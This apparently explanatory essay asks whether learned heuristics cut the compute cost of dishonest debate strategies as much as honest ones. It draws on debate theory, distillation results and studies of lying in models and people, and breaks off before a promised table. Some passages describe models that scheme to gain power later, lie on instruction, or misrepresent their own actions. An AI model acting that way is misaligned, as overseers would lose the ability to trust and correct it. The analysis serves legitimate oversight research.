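# Whether learned heuristics cheapen dishonest strategies as much as honest ones

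## What it means for training to make honesty or dishonesty cheap

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The method works as intended only if honest argument tends to win. But researchers have found that an honest debater may need far more computation than a dishonest one to win the same argument. Training could shrink that gap, because a trained model can replace slow step-by-step reasoning with fast heuristics. But a model can also learn heuristics for arguing dishonestly, in which case the gap might stay the same or grow.

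### The debate game and the price of honest play

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version of the game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to raise its chance of winning. Because the reward depends only on the judge's verdict, training rewards truth only to the extent that the judge favours it.

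Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. This single line of objection and reply leads to a point the judge can settle without comparing every destination on Earth.

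All this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, the conjecture that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated it as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting, and they offered some early evidence. In one experiment, two programs argued over which digit a hidden image showed, revealing six pixels in total to a judge that was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels. When one program was honest and the other had committed in advance to a lie, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But both programs searched 10,000 simulated lines of play per move, so the result doesn't show which side would have needed more search.

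The theory in the 2018 paper also ignores how much computation a strategy takes. It gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so a refutation that takes a lot of computation is as good as one that takes little. Real models have limits, and Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that these limits matter. They ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often, with little effort, build an obfuscated argument that was hard to refute. This is a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

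Later theory has mostly tried to limit the effort honest debaters need by changing the rules of debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which honest play wins in a manageable (polynomial) number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. However, the debaters must be able to write out the full reasoning in a form that people could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement and still keeps the honest side's effort close to its opponent's, provided that correct arguments do not depend on tiny changes in the probability of their parts. For the same class of problems, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best policy whatever the opponent does. It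 also proves that no set of rules that treats human judgment as a black box can be asymptotically more efficient. The 2018 conjecture has therefore been proved for some rules and some problems, but outside them honest play can still take more effort than dishonest play.

Learned heuristics can reduce the computation a model needs to answer a question without reducing the computation it needs to win a debate about the answer, which is what matters in debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a hypothetical problem whose human-checkable argument is about as long as a language model's entire training data, although the model has learned heuristics that solve it in a few steps. The model could answer easily but would not have enough computation to defend its answer. Barnes and Christiano had the same worry that a model's learned concepts may let it answer the original question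 quickly without helping it find the flaw in an opponent's argument.

### Amortization, run-time cost and the speed penalty

Amortization means doing a large amount of work once so that each later use takes little. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, take the word from accounting, where it means gradually writing off the initial cost of an asset. In their field, statistics, the asset is a neural network that takes a lot of computation to train and then produces each new estimate almost instantly. They also give the example of the language model BLOOM. Training it took about 433 megawatt-hours, roughly what 72 Australian households use in a year, and afterwards it could produce a piece of text with less energy than it takes to boil water for a cup of tea.

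As a formula:

total cost = training cost + N × run-time cost

Here N is the number of times the model is used, and run-time cost is the computation a strategy takes each time it is played. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same equation for reasoning models and notes that computation spent in training benefits all N uses, while computation spent at run time benefits only one. Extra training reduces total computation once N exceeds the extra training computation divided by the computation saved per use. Suppose that training with 9 million tokens of computation (a token is a word or piece of a word) cuts an answer from 1,000 tokens to 100. This saves 900 tokens per answer, which offsets the training after 10,000 answers. Popular models easily pass such thresholds, which is why *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) finds that even a small saving per token can offset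 a substantial amount of extra training.

Training gives the model a learned heuristic, a fast habit stored in its weights that replaces step-by-step reasoning, usually with some loss of accuracy. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the company DatologyAI, compares it to a chess expert who sees a strong move at a glance instead of searching for it. The company trained a small image-and-text model on concise, correct answers. The model averaged about 30 tokens per response and scored 69.1%, while Qwen3.5-4B, another model of the same size, averaged 1,284 tokens and scored 70.4%. The two did not get the same questions right, so the short answers were evidently not just the long reasoning compressed.

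Token counts are a reasonable measure of how much computation a model uses at run time. DatologyAI uses the approximation that a model that applies all its parameters to every token performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. Within one model, twice the tokens therefore means about twice the computation, but this comparison fails across models of different sizes. The most relevant tokens here are reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes for itself before it answers. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, treat the number of reasoning tokens as a rough counterpart of human reaction time. They note that OpenAI reports this number to its customers even though it hides the text.

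Developers can train a model with a speed penalty, which lowers the reward for using more computation, most simply by subtracting a fixed amount per token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) includes a test of this kind of penalty. A small language model earned 1 point for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and lost 0.005 points for every token it wrote. After 50 training steps, its average response on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, had fallen from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward calculated from those figures rose from about 0.15 to about 0.21, even though the model got many more problems wrong.

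That experiment didn't involve lying, but the same trade-off is the one to worry about in debate. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) also found that models became more honest the longer they reasoned, which suggests that length may matter to honesty for reasons other than the computation it requires.

### Honest and dishonest strategies

When comparing how much computation honest and dishonest strategies take, it is better to judge a debater's honesty by what its answer depends on than by whether it says true things. Judging by truth confuses what a model knows with what it does with that knowledge.

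An honest strategy is to report what the model's information supports, including how uncertain that information is, and to defend the report when challenged. A dishonest strategy is any way of winning approval that does not depend on whether the model's information supports the answer. In principle, one can tell them apart by changing the information while keeping the judge's tastes fixed, because the honest answer changes with the information.

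In the passport example, suppose Bob says expedited service takes two weeks, and everything he has learned indicates this. If the passport office changed the time to six weeks yesterday, his reply is false but he is still honest. If he instead says two weeks because judges like hopeful replies, and would have said so whatever the records showed, he is playing dishonestly even if two weeks is right.

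Measurements of honesty in language models can make the same distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first asks a model a question neutrally, to find out what it believes, and then asks again while pressuring it to deceive. The model is honest if its statement matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the facts. A sincere error therefore lowers the model's accuracy score but not its honesty score. The benchmark defines a lie in the usual philosophical way, as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and intends the listener to accept.

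Dishonest strategies, as defined above, include answering without regard to truth as well as lying. Morales and colleagues test this indifference separately from lying and call it bullshit, a term they borrow from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The distinction matters a good deal for how much computation each one takes, because a liar has to know the truth in order to contradict it, while an indifferent speaker need not represent it at all. Both count as dishonest because neither strategy's success depends on the model saying what its information supports.

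Honest play includes stating an answer, defending it, and working out how sure to be. Sometimes the right report is that the question is too hard. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that the ignorance is justified, which also takes computation.

### Two meanings of "equally cheapened"

Suppose honest play initially takes 1,000 tokens and dishonest play takes 100, and training then reduces both "equally". This could mean that both token counts fall by the same proportion or by the same number of tokens.

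If the number of tokens each strategy uses falls tenfold, honest play goes from 1,000 tokens to 100 and dishonest play from 100 to 10. Honest play still uses ten times as many tokens, but the gap shrinks from 900 tokens to 90. How much a speed penalty favours dishonesty depends on that gap, so at 0.001 points per token, dishonesty's advantage falls from 0.9 points to 0.09.

To see how much that is, count a win as 1 point and a loss as 0. Write p for a strategy's chance of winning, c for its cost in tokens and λ for the penalty per token. The average reward is then p − λc, and honest play earns more than dishonest play when

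p(honest) − p(dishonest) > λ × [c(honest) − c(dishonest)]

Before training, honesty had to win 90 percentage points more often than dishonesty to be worth the effort, and almost no judge could produce that gap. Training cut the effort for both strategies tenfold, so honesty now needs a gap of only nine points, which a decent judge could produce.

Other patterns of saving give very different results:

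| What training does | Honest cost | Dishonest cost | Ratio | Gap | Advantage to dishonesty at 0.001 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Cuts both tenfold | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.09 |
| Saves each side 90 tokens | 910 | 10 | 91 | 900 | 0.90 |
| Cuts only honest play tenfold | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts only dishonest play tenfold | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 990 | 0.99 |

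In the last row, only dishonest play comes to need fewer tokens. The ratio of honest to dishonest token use rises from 10 to 100, but dishonest play's advantage under the per-token penalty grows only from 0.90 to 0.99, because dishonest play already used so few tokens that there was little left to save. Under such a penalty, the advantage depends almost entirely on whether training reduces the much larger number of tokens that honest play uses.

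The effect is different if each debater has a fixed token budget per question and no penalty for using it. The ratio and the gap then matter only insofar as they affect whether each strategy fits the budget. With a limit of 500 tokens, only dishonest play fits before training. If training cuts the tokens each strategy needs tenfold, both fit and honesty is no longer at a disadvantage. With a limit of 50 tokens, neither fits at first and only dishonest play fits after the same cut, so an equal proportional reduction gives dishonesty an advantage it did not have before. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, both strategies fit before and after training, so the reduction makes no difference.

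The ratio is especially important when one budget has to cover many claims. With 10,000 tokens, a debater could make 100 dishonest claims or 10 honest ones before training. If training cut the tokens needed for each kind of claim tenfold, the same budget would cover 1,000 dishonest claims or 100 honest ones. The debater could still make ten times as many dishonest claims as honest ones, and the same would be true after any equal proportional cut.

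The two strategies also differ on the training side of the formula. If training cuts the tokens each strategy uses by a factor of ten, honest play saves 900 tokens per use and dishonest play saves 90. These savings would offset the 9 million tokens of extra training from the earlier example after 10,000 honest uses or 100,000 dishonest ones. A developer who wants to minimize total tokens across training and use therefore gains more from making honest play habitual. But the reward in a debate does not subtract the tokens used in training. The amount of training each habit needs instead affects the outcome through how readily the training process finds that habit.

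These numbers rest on two simplifications. The first is that each side's chance of winning stays fixed, although the school-mathematics experiment shows that a shorter answer can be a worse one. The second is that honest play starts out requiring more computation than dishonest play. That fits debates with obfuscated arguments, but it is not a general rule. When Morales and colleagues told models to answer multiple-choice questions truthfully or to lie, the truthful answers took fewer reasoning tokens.

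### The two opposing arguments

One argument is that truth is easier to learn, because true statements are consistent with one another and can all be generated from a single model of the world, while falsehoods have to be maintained separately. On this view, training should make honest play easier by more than it does dishonest play, and might eventually remove the disadvantage of playing honestly.

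The opposing argument is that learned heuristics are best at producing plausible answers that contain little a judge could check, which is what a dishonest debater needs. If so, training should reduce the effort of dishonest play at least as much as that of honest play, and the honest debater would still have to work slowly through the particular case, which no heuristic can replace.

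## Which kinds of reasoning become cheap through training

Both arguments make assumptions about which kinds of reasoning a model can learn to do quickly. Researchers have studied this mostly on tasks unrelated to lying or debate, such as puzzles, school mathematics and questions that combine several facts. Training let models do some of these tasks with very little compute at run time, but it reduced the compute needed for others by almost nothing. The difference seems to depend on how the task is structured, not directly on whether the answers are true.

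### How slow reasoning becomes a fast habit

The usual method for training a model to answer without reasoning at length is called distillation. A model first reasons at length about a question and reaches an answer. The developer then discards the reasoning and trains the model to give that answer directly from the question. With enough examples, the model may learn to answer new questions of the same kind without the intermediate reasoning.

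Developers also train widely used models to answer without written reasoning. The Qwen3 models can work with or without it, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains how. To switch the reasoning off, the software puts an empty reasoning section at the start of the model's reply, and the developers train the model to answer immediately after it. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes by imitating the largest ones.

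The statisticians' networks described earlier are an older version of this idea, called amortized inference. Inference here means working backwards from data to what probably produced it. The trained network replaces a separate search for the best explanation of each new piece of data. Gershman and Goodman proposed in 2014 that people also reuse earlier inferences. Dasgupta and colleagues added in 2020 that a mind with limited capacity will be most accurate on the questions it meets most often.

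One shared network usually fits each case less well than a separate search would. The accuracy lost this way is the amortization gap:

amortization gap = score of the best case-by-case answer − score of the shared network's answer

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this gap in models that learn to describe images with short codes. They scored the shared network's answers by how well the codes accounted for the images, then optimized the answer for each image separately until the score stopped improving. For handwritten digits, the gap was 1.34 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 48% of the total error in inference. It was 58% for pictures of clothing and 72% for a simplified set of photographs. The remaining error came from limits on the form an answer could take, which more searching would not remove.

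The shared network lost the most on the hardest images. Giving it more capacity reduced the gap for clothing from 4.22 nats to 3.09. But these are averages, and a debater's opponent can steer the debate towards the cases where a heuristic does worst.

### Distilling written reasoning into direct answers

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) reports an early test of distillation on several tasks. System 2 and System 1 are psychologists' names for deliberate and automatic thinking. The researchers used the language model Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and pupil, and never gave it the correct answers. The table shows the model's accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens it wrote.

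| Task | Direct answer | With intermediate reasoning | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% (27) | 44.5% (42) | 98.0% (26) |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1% (62) | 77.2% (112) | 75.7% (50) |
| Trivia questions containing a biased opinion | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |
| Picking the better of two replies, as people judged them | 32.0% (4) | 49.1% (2,118) | 58.4% (4) |
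| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.6% (57) | 52.8% (270) | 7.1% (18) |

The distilled model did better than its own slow reasoning in three of the five tasks, which is possible because the researchers filtered the training answers. For the letter task, they ran the slow method eight times per question and kept the majority answer, which removed many chance errors. Without the filter, the distilled model scored 87.5% instead of 98%.

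The judging task had the largest reduction in tokens. The slow method used about 2,100 tokens to list criteria, score the replies on each one and average the results, while the distilled model used four. On MT-bench, a set of comparisons from outside its training data, the distilled model agreed with human experts 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the slow method.

Distillation clearly failed on mathematics. After training on 7,461 questions and answers, the model did no better than one that answered directly without this training. About 57% of the training answers were correct, so faulty answers cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers trained for 5,000 steps on mathematics and only three on the letter task, so stopping too early does not explain the failure either. They suggest that mathematics needs a very different kind of reasoning, but leave open exactly when distillation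 works.

*Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) describes another way to shorten reasoning. The researchers trained models further to reason about long documents, then blended the new weights with the old ones. At a blending strength of 0.5, a model wrote out its reasoning and averaged 1,637 tokens per answer. At 0.25, it averaged 132 tokens and showed no explicit reasoning, but the paper reports that it kept the benefit of the training. Reading documents is closer to ordinary use than joining letters, so distillation isn't limited to toy problems.

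### What models can do without written reasoning

Language models can struggle to answer without written reasoning because they process each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training this takes in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They invented a set of people and relationships and trained small models on the individual facts, along with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" With 500 people and 20 types of relationship, about 20,000 training questions were enough for two-step questions. Three-step questions took ten times as many, and four-step questions took a hundred times as many, or about two million. The number of layers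 the models needed also grew in proportion to the number of steps.

Most of this growth came from the number of possible combinations. Twenty relationships make 400 two-step combinations but 160,000 four-step ones. When the researchers used only one relationship for each of the first two steps, the models learned four-step questions from the original 20,000 examples. The models could therefore learn a long chain from less data when half of its steps were always the same.

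A model can also know every relevant fact and still fail to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on every individual fact in an invented world, but used only some of those facts in two-step training questions. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been used in the two-step training questions. Otherwise, its accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued. Its later layers had learned to output facts that earlier layers had already looked up, but could not look up another fact. Running the same layers twice largely solved this, because the layers that looked up the first fact could then look up the second.

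Much larger models show similar limits. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked large open models for immediate answers. DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 54% of questions like "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", but only 21% of those that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. On the two-fact questions, Kimi K2 scored 27%, and Kimi K2.5, which had also trained on written reasoning, scored 39% with that reasoning switched off.

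*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many steps a model can work through without writing anything. In its puzzle, several paths of equal length lead away from a starting point, and the model has to name the first stop on the path to a given target. To do better than guessing, it has to trace the whole path. The researchers trained each model on paths of a single length and rewarded only the correct final answer. A tiny model learned to trace three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned five. GPT-5.4, which they could not train, traced seven after seeing examples in its prompt.

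Models trained directly on six-step puzzles never did better than guessing, but some models that had learned shorter puzzles could then solve puzzles of up to eight steps at better than chance. So models could carry out longer calculations than they could discover from final answers alone. A model taught to write out each step solved twenty-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

The newest model measured here dates from March 2026, so today's best models may manage more steps. But going from a tiny model to GPT-4o added only two steps to what training could discover, which suggests that size alone raises the limit slowly.

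### Four conditions that favour amortization

These results suggest four conditions under which training can replace slow reasoning with a fast habit.

The task should have recurring structure. The letter task uses the same procedure every time, while each mathematics problem calls for its own sequence of calculations. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the internal states of models writing out their reasoning. These states usually allowed good predictions of only the next two tokens, and allowed predictions further ahead only on tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. For some recurring tasks, written reasoning may add nothing. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every model tested was better at spotting attempts to hijack an AI system through its input when it answered without reasoning first. The test allowed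 only a little reasoning, though, so longer reasoning might have helped.

Training should also give frequent feedback, including on partial progress. In the path puzzle, a model that traced five of the six steps learned nothing from doing so. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which small models learned to trace at least 15 steps without writing them out, because their training mixed easy puzzles with hard ones. Yao and colleagues likewise needed far fewer examples when they introduced shorter questions first.

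The calculation should need few serial steps, where each step depends on the result of the one before. Independent steps are less of a problem because a network can carry them out in parallel. In the path puzzle, larger models handled more branches easily but were only slightly better at longer paths.

Finally, the task should tolerate small errors, because a shared heuristic will usually have some amortization gap. Suppose that a heuristic gets each claim right with probability 1 − e, and that errors are independent. The chance that all n claims in an argument are right is then

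(1 − e)^n

If a heuristic gets 5% of claims wrong, an argument that needs 20 correct claims is right only about 36% of the time. The heuristic can therefore be good enough for answering questions but much too unreliable for building long proofs.

None of these conditions requires an answer to be true. Distillation trains a model to reproduce whatever answers the slow process gave, and the filter in the 2024 experiments checked those answers for consistency but not correctness. A false answer that the slow process gave every time would pass the filter and become a habit as easily as a true one. If training does favour honesty, it must be because honest play meets these conditions more often than dishonest play does.

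### Which parts of honest and dishonest play meet the conditions

Honest and dishonest play each combine several tasks, and some of these are much easier to turn into habits than others.

In the vacation debate, an honest debater may need to recall that expedited passport service takes two weeks. A model can easily learn to do this quickly because it is a single fact that many people ask about. Working out whether this traveller will have a passport in time is harder, because the debater has to combine the processing time with the departure date and perhaps a postal delay. That takes only a few steps, but the combination may be new, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing each fact would not guarantee a quick correct answer.

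Models can clearly learn some honest habits. In the trivia experiment, the slow method rewrote the question to remove the biased opinion and then answered it. After distillation, the model resisted the bias without rewriting anything and used about a third as many tokens as before training. Resisting a suggestion is useful to an honest debater, and it met the conditions well because the same kind of distraction kept coming back and ignoring it took few steps.

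Honest play also includes checking an opponent's argument. Short, familiar mistakes should be easy to learn to spot, but finding the flaw in a long, unfamiliar argument may not meet several of the conditions.

Some parts of dishonest play fit the conditions at least as well. A confident tone, a vague reply or a standard excuse can work in thousands of unrelated debates, and none requires many steps. The judging experiment also shows that a model can learn to predict, in four tokens, which of two replies people will prefer. That ability could help an honest debater explain a true answer, but a dishonest one could use it to choose an answer without working out whether it is true.

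Other dishonest tasks are harder to reduce to habit. A lie about a particular case has to fit the facts the judge already has, and the liar may have to adjust it after each new question. These steps depend on one another, and a single contradiction can expose the lie. The conditions favour short, repeated moves in both honest and dishonest play, so which side benefits more depends on how much of its work consists of such moves.

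In the basic debate game, reward depends only on the verdict, so a persuasive phrase that slightly raises the chance of winning in most debates will earn some reward almost from the start. A long check that helps only when every step is right will earn very little until the model has nearly mastered it, as happened with the six-step puzzles. Simple persuasive habits are therefore probably easier to learn, unless the training also rewards intermediate steps or starts with short arguments. These habits need not be dishonest, since stating a true answer clearly is also a simple habit.

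### What happens to a conclusion once it becomes a habit

Deceptive behaviour that researchers trained into models alongside written reasoning has persisted after that reasoning was removed, so such deception does not always need it.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, which an honest model doesn't need to do. As an illustration, Carlsmith supposes that this reasoning takes ten of the 10,000 steps available for each input, or 0.1% of the model's computation. The model would use those ten steps on every input if it had to repeat the reasoning, and Carlsmith discusses how it might store the results instead.

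The model could avoid this by caching the conclusion "do well in training" and acting on it without working it out again. But Carlsmith notes that a cached conclusion might take up space in the model's weights, as a goal does. Training could also keep changing it. Once the cached conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training might fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a model that behaves well without the ulterior motive.

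Caching also works better for some conclusions than for others. A model could reuse "do well in training" everywhere, but it would have to judge each time whether it is safe to act against its overseers. Similarly, a debater can store the general lesson that judges like confident answers, but whether a particular judge will catch a particular lie depends on what that judge knows and what the opponent is about to say.

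## Kinds of dishonesty and what each costs before and after practice

Dishonest play includes lies, false stories kept up over many questions, indifference to truth, and evasion. These take very different amounts of work, so it helps to separate them from each other and from honest mistakes, which can look exactly like lies.

### One question answered five ways

Suppose a traveller leaves in three weeks and asks a model whether a new passport will arrive in time. Expedited service now takes six weeks, so the right answer is no. The model knows this in every case except the honest mistake, where its information is out of date and gives two weeks.

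| Kind | Answer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | "Yes, it takes two weeks." | Find the true answer, hold it back and choose a false one |
| Sustained false story | "Yes, it takes two weeks," and then an invented reason why the passport office's website says six | Everything a lie needs, and then fit each new answer to the earlier ones and to what the listener knows |
| Indifference to truth | "Yes, it takes two weeks," because people like reassuring answers | Produce something the listener will probably accept |
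| Evasion | "Times vary, but most people who apply promptly are fine." | Produce something relevant that nobody can easily check |
| Honest mistake | "Yes, it takes two weeks," because that is what the model's information supports | Find the answer and report it |

Four of the five answers contain the same sentence, so a judge who reads only the words cannot tell those four apart. Changing the model's information would again reveal more. The mistaken model would correct itself, the indifferent one would give the same answer, and a lying model that learned two weeks was now correct would have to change its answer to keep lying.

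To lie, a person has to recall the truth, suppress it and come up with a substitute. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar account by Walczyk and colleagues, in which people recall the truth, decide whether and how to alter it, construct the lie and then deliver it. Each step can add time. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) tested how choosing a substitute affects response time by varying how many false answers were available. Lying slowed people down more when they had two or three possible lies than when they had only one.

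A false story takes more work to sustain with each question. A story with n separate claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could contradict each other, or 10 pairs for five claims and 190 for twenty. Rehearsal helps only with questions the liar expects. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* describes an experiment in which interviewers asked unexpected questions, such as a request to draw the layout of a place. Liars struggled with these more than truth-tellers did, and the researchers correctly classified 80% of people from their answers.

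A speaker who is indifferent to the truth doesn't need to know it or suppress it. Frankfurt's bullshitter has an aim, such as making a good impression, and tries to hide this indifference. Morales and colleagues use a narrower definition that leaves out both the aim and the concealment, and compare it to what Hicks and colleagues called "soft bullshit" in 2024. A debater trained to win is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter because it has an aim. It can ignore the truth about passports, but it still has to predict what the judge will accept.

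How much effort evasion takes depends on whether the model knows the answer. A model that knows the passport will be late and avoids saying so has to find the truth and withhold it, but it doesn't have to invent a falsehood. This is close to a lie by omission. A model that has no idea how long passports take can give the same vague reply without looking anything up, which takes no more effort than indifference.

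A model that makes an honest mistake starts with different information than one that gives a true answer, but it follows the same steps, so both should take about the same amount of computation.

### What a one-word lie costs inside a model

A model can do extra work to lie without writing any extra tokens. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, looked for this work inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. They separated lies from honest mistakes by comparing how often the model gave a wrong answer with and without a reason to lie:

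rate of honest mistakes = 1 − P(true answer)

rate of lying = 1 − P(true answer | intent to lie)

In one example, the researchers told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, then checked which word each layer was closest to predicting before the reply began. At the formatting markers between the question and the reply, the middle and later layers were closest to predicting "Sydney" and "Melbourne", as if the model were trying out possible lies. When the researchers disabled parts of the early and middle layers at those markers, the model often told the truth instead. It did not use the markers this way when asked for the truth.

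The model has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Disabling 12 of them reduced lying to about the rate of honest mistakes. So the lies depended on some processing that true answers did not need.

But even with this extra processing, the one-word lie "Sydney" takes as much computation as the truth, "Canberra", because every token passes through the same layers. Simple lies about well-known facts already fit into that fixed amount. A lie takes more computation only if the model has to write more tokens to produce it, which is what Morales and colleagues measured.

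### Reasoning tokens under instructions to lie

Morales and colleagues wrote 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some involved applying a given rule, some were about what is the case, and others were about what someone should do. The researchers told the model to answer each question as a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter", someone who speaks "without regard for whether it is actually true or false". The model had to think step by step and then answer with a single letter.

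The researchers expected lies to take the most reasoning tokens and indifferent answers the fewest. The three models gave the correct answer at least 99.9% of the time as truth-tellers and a wrong one at least 96% of the time as liars. The researchers left the exceptions out of the comparison.

| Model | Tokens for truth, compared with lies | Tokens for truth, compared with indifference | Correct answers when told to be indifferent |
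|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

GPT-OSS used about twice as many reasoning tokens to lie as to tell the truth, and Qwen used about three times as many. The figure for Gemma understates the difference because it counts only replies in which Gemma reasoned. Gemma skipped reasoning for 28.4% of questions as a truth-teller, but for only 5.8% as a liar.

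The kind of question mattered too. When Gemma had to apply a rule, lying took 22.7% more tokens than telling the truth, but on questions of fact there was no clear difference. Morales and colleagues suggest that the factual questions needed too few steps for a gap to appear.

The prediction about indifference was wrong. Indifferent answers took more tokens than true ones in all three models, and in Qwen they took 29.4% more than lies. But the models may not have been very indifferent. Picking one of four options at random gives the right answer about 25% of the time. GPT-OSS was right 76.1% of the time, so it probably often worked out the answer anyway. Gemma was right only 11.9% of the time, which is hard to do without some idea of which answer to avoid.

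The models' instructions to disregard the truth and to think carefully also conflicted, and GPT-OSS sometimes used tokens on this conflict.

Morales and colleagues offer several explanations for why the models used more tokens when lying. In some of the written reasoning, the models found the correct answer, ruled it out and then chose among the other three, much as the three-step account of lying predicts. Sometimes they ranked the wrong answers by how convincing they sounded. But the models also used tokens to work out what a liar is supposed to do and to check that their answer fitted the role. A truth-teller's role is simpler, so some of the gap may come from understanding the instructions.

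Another possibility is that lying went against a trained habit of honesty. Developers train these models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Qwen's reasoning sometimes included speculation that the instruction to lie was a safety test. Such a habit would fit the finding in *Think Before You Lie* that longer reasoning made models more honest. The researchers did not count how often each kind of reasoning appeared, so their examples cannot show how much each contributed.

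All of these were roles assigned by prompts, and the models had not practised them. A model that had won thousands of debates by lying would not need to work out what a liar does, and might have no habit of honesty left to overcome. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that a model without honesty training might put little effort into being untruthful. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), which they also cite, found in a later analysis that four models reasoned for longer when they misrepresented their own actions without being told to deceive. Role-playing is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, but those models had not practised deception either.

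The test was also narrow. The models chose their lies from a list and faced no follow-up questions, so they never had to keep a lie consistent across answers. They could not evade the question, because they had to answer with one letter.

### How much longer people take to lie

Psychologists have directly tested how practice affects lying, but in people. They usually measure the added difficulty of a lie as the extra time a person takes to answer falsely instead of truthfully.

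Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies, with 3,307 participants in total, that timed answers on a computer. In the studies that reported average times, lying took 115 milliseconds longer on average than telling the truth. The standardized difference, which divides the gap by a measure of how much people's times vary, was 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for unpublished studies. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. No study found that lying was reliably faster than telling the truth.

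The gap in speed between true and false answers did not depend on how many trials a study had. This is only weak evidence against an effect of practice, because most of the studies had people give at least as many true answers as false ones. If practice made both faster by the same amount, the gap would stay the same.

People could also hide the gap. In 17 further studies, researchers told participants how the test worked or how to beat it, and the standardized difference fell to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Some participants had slowed down their true answers. Similarly, *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018) found that an extra mental task narrowed the gap by slowing true answers, so a smaller gap does not always mean that lying has become easier.

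### Whether practice makes lying easier for people

Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, found the largest effect of practice. They showed 48 people a series of names, dates and towns, some of them the participant's own. In the truthful round, participants pressed one key for "self" when they saw their own details and another for "other" when they saw someone else's. In the deceptive round they did the opposite, pretending to be another person. The researchers mixed in the words "SELF" and "OTHER", which always required the matching key, so that people could not just swap the two keys.

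All participants did both rounds twice. Between the two attempts, a control group did an unrelated task, a second group learned how the test worked and was told to lie faster, and a third group got the same instructions plus 360 practice trials. The control group's gap did not change. Instructions alone reduced the gap from 112 milliseconds to 63, and instructions with practice reduced it from 109 to 16, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

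So practice nearly removed the extra time these particular lies took. But each person saw the same six details throughout, and could have learned to connect their own hometown directly with "other", a stored answer they could give without first recalling the truth. Hu and colleagues did not test whether people had also become faster at lying about anything else.

Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Learning to Lie*. They asked 42 students yes-or-no questions about what they had done that day, such as whether they had drunk water. The students had to lie or answer truthfully depending on the colour of the answer labels. During training, one group lied on 75% of the questions, another on 50% and a third on 25%. Before and after training, every group lied on half.

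The researchers used two sets of questions and varied the proportion of lies only in the training set. During training, the 75% group always lied on that set, and the 25% group always answered it truthfully. On the other set, every group lied half the time throughout. The table shows how many milliseconds longer a lie took than a true answer.

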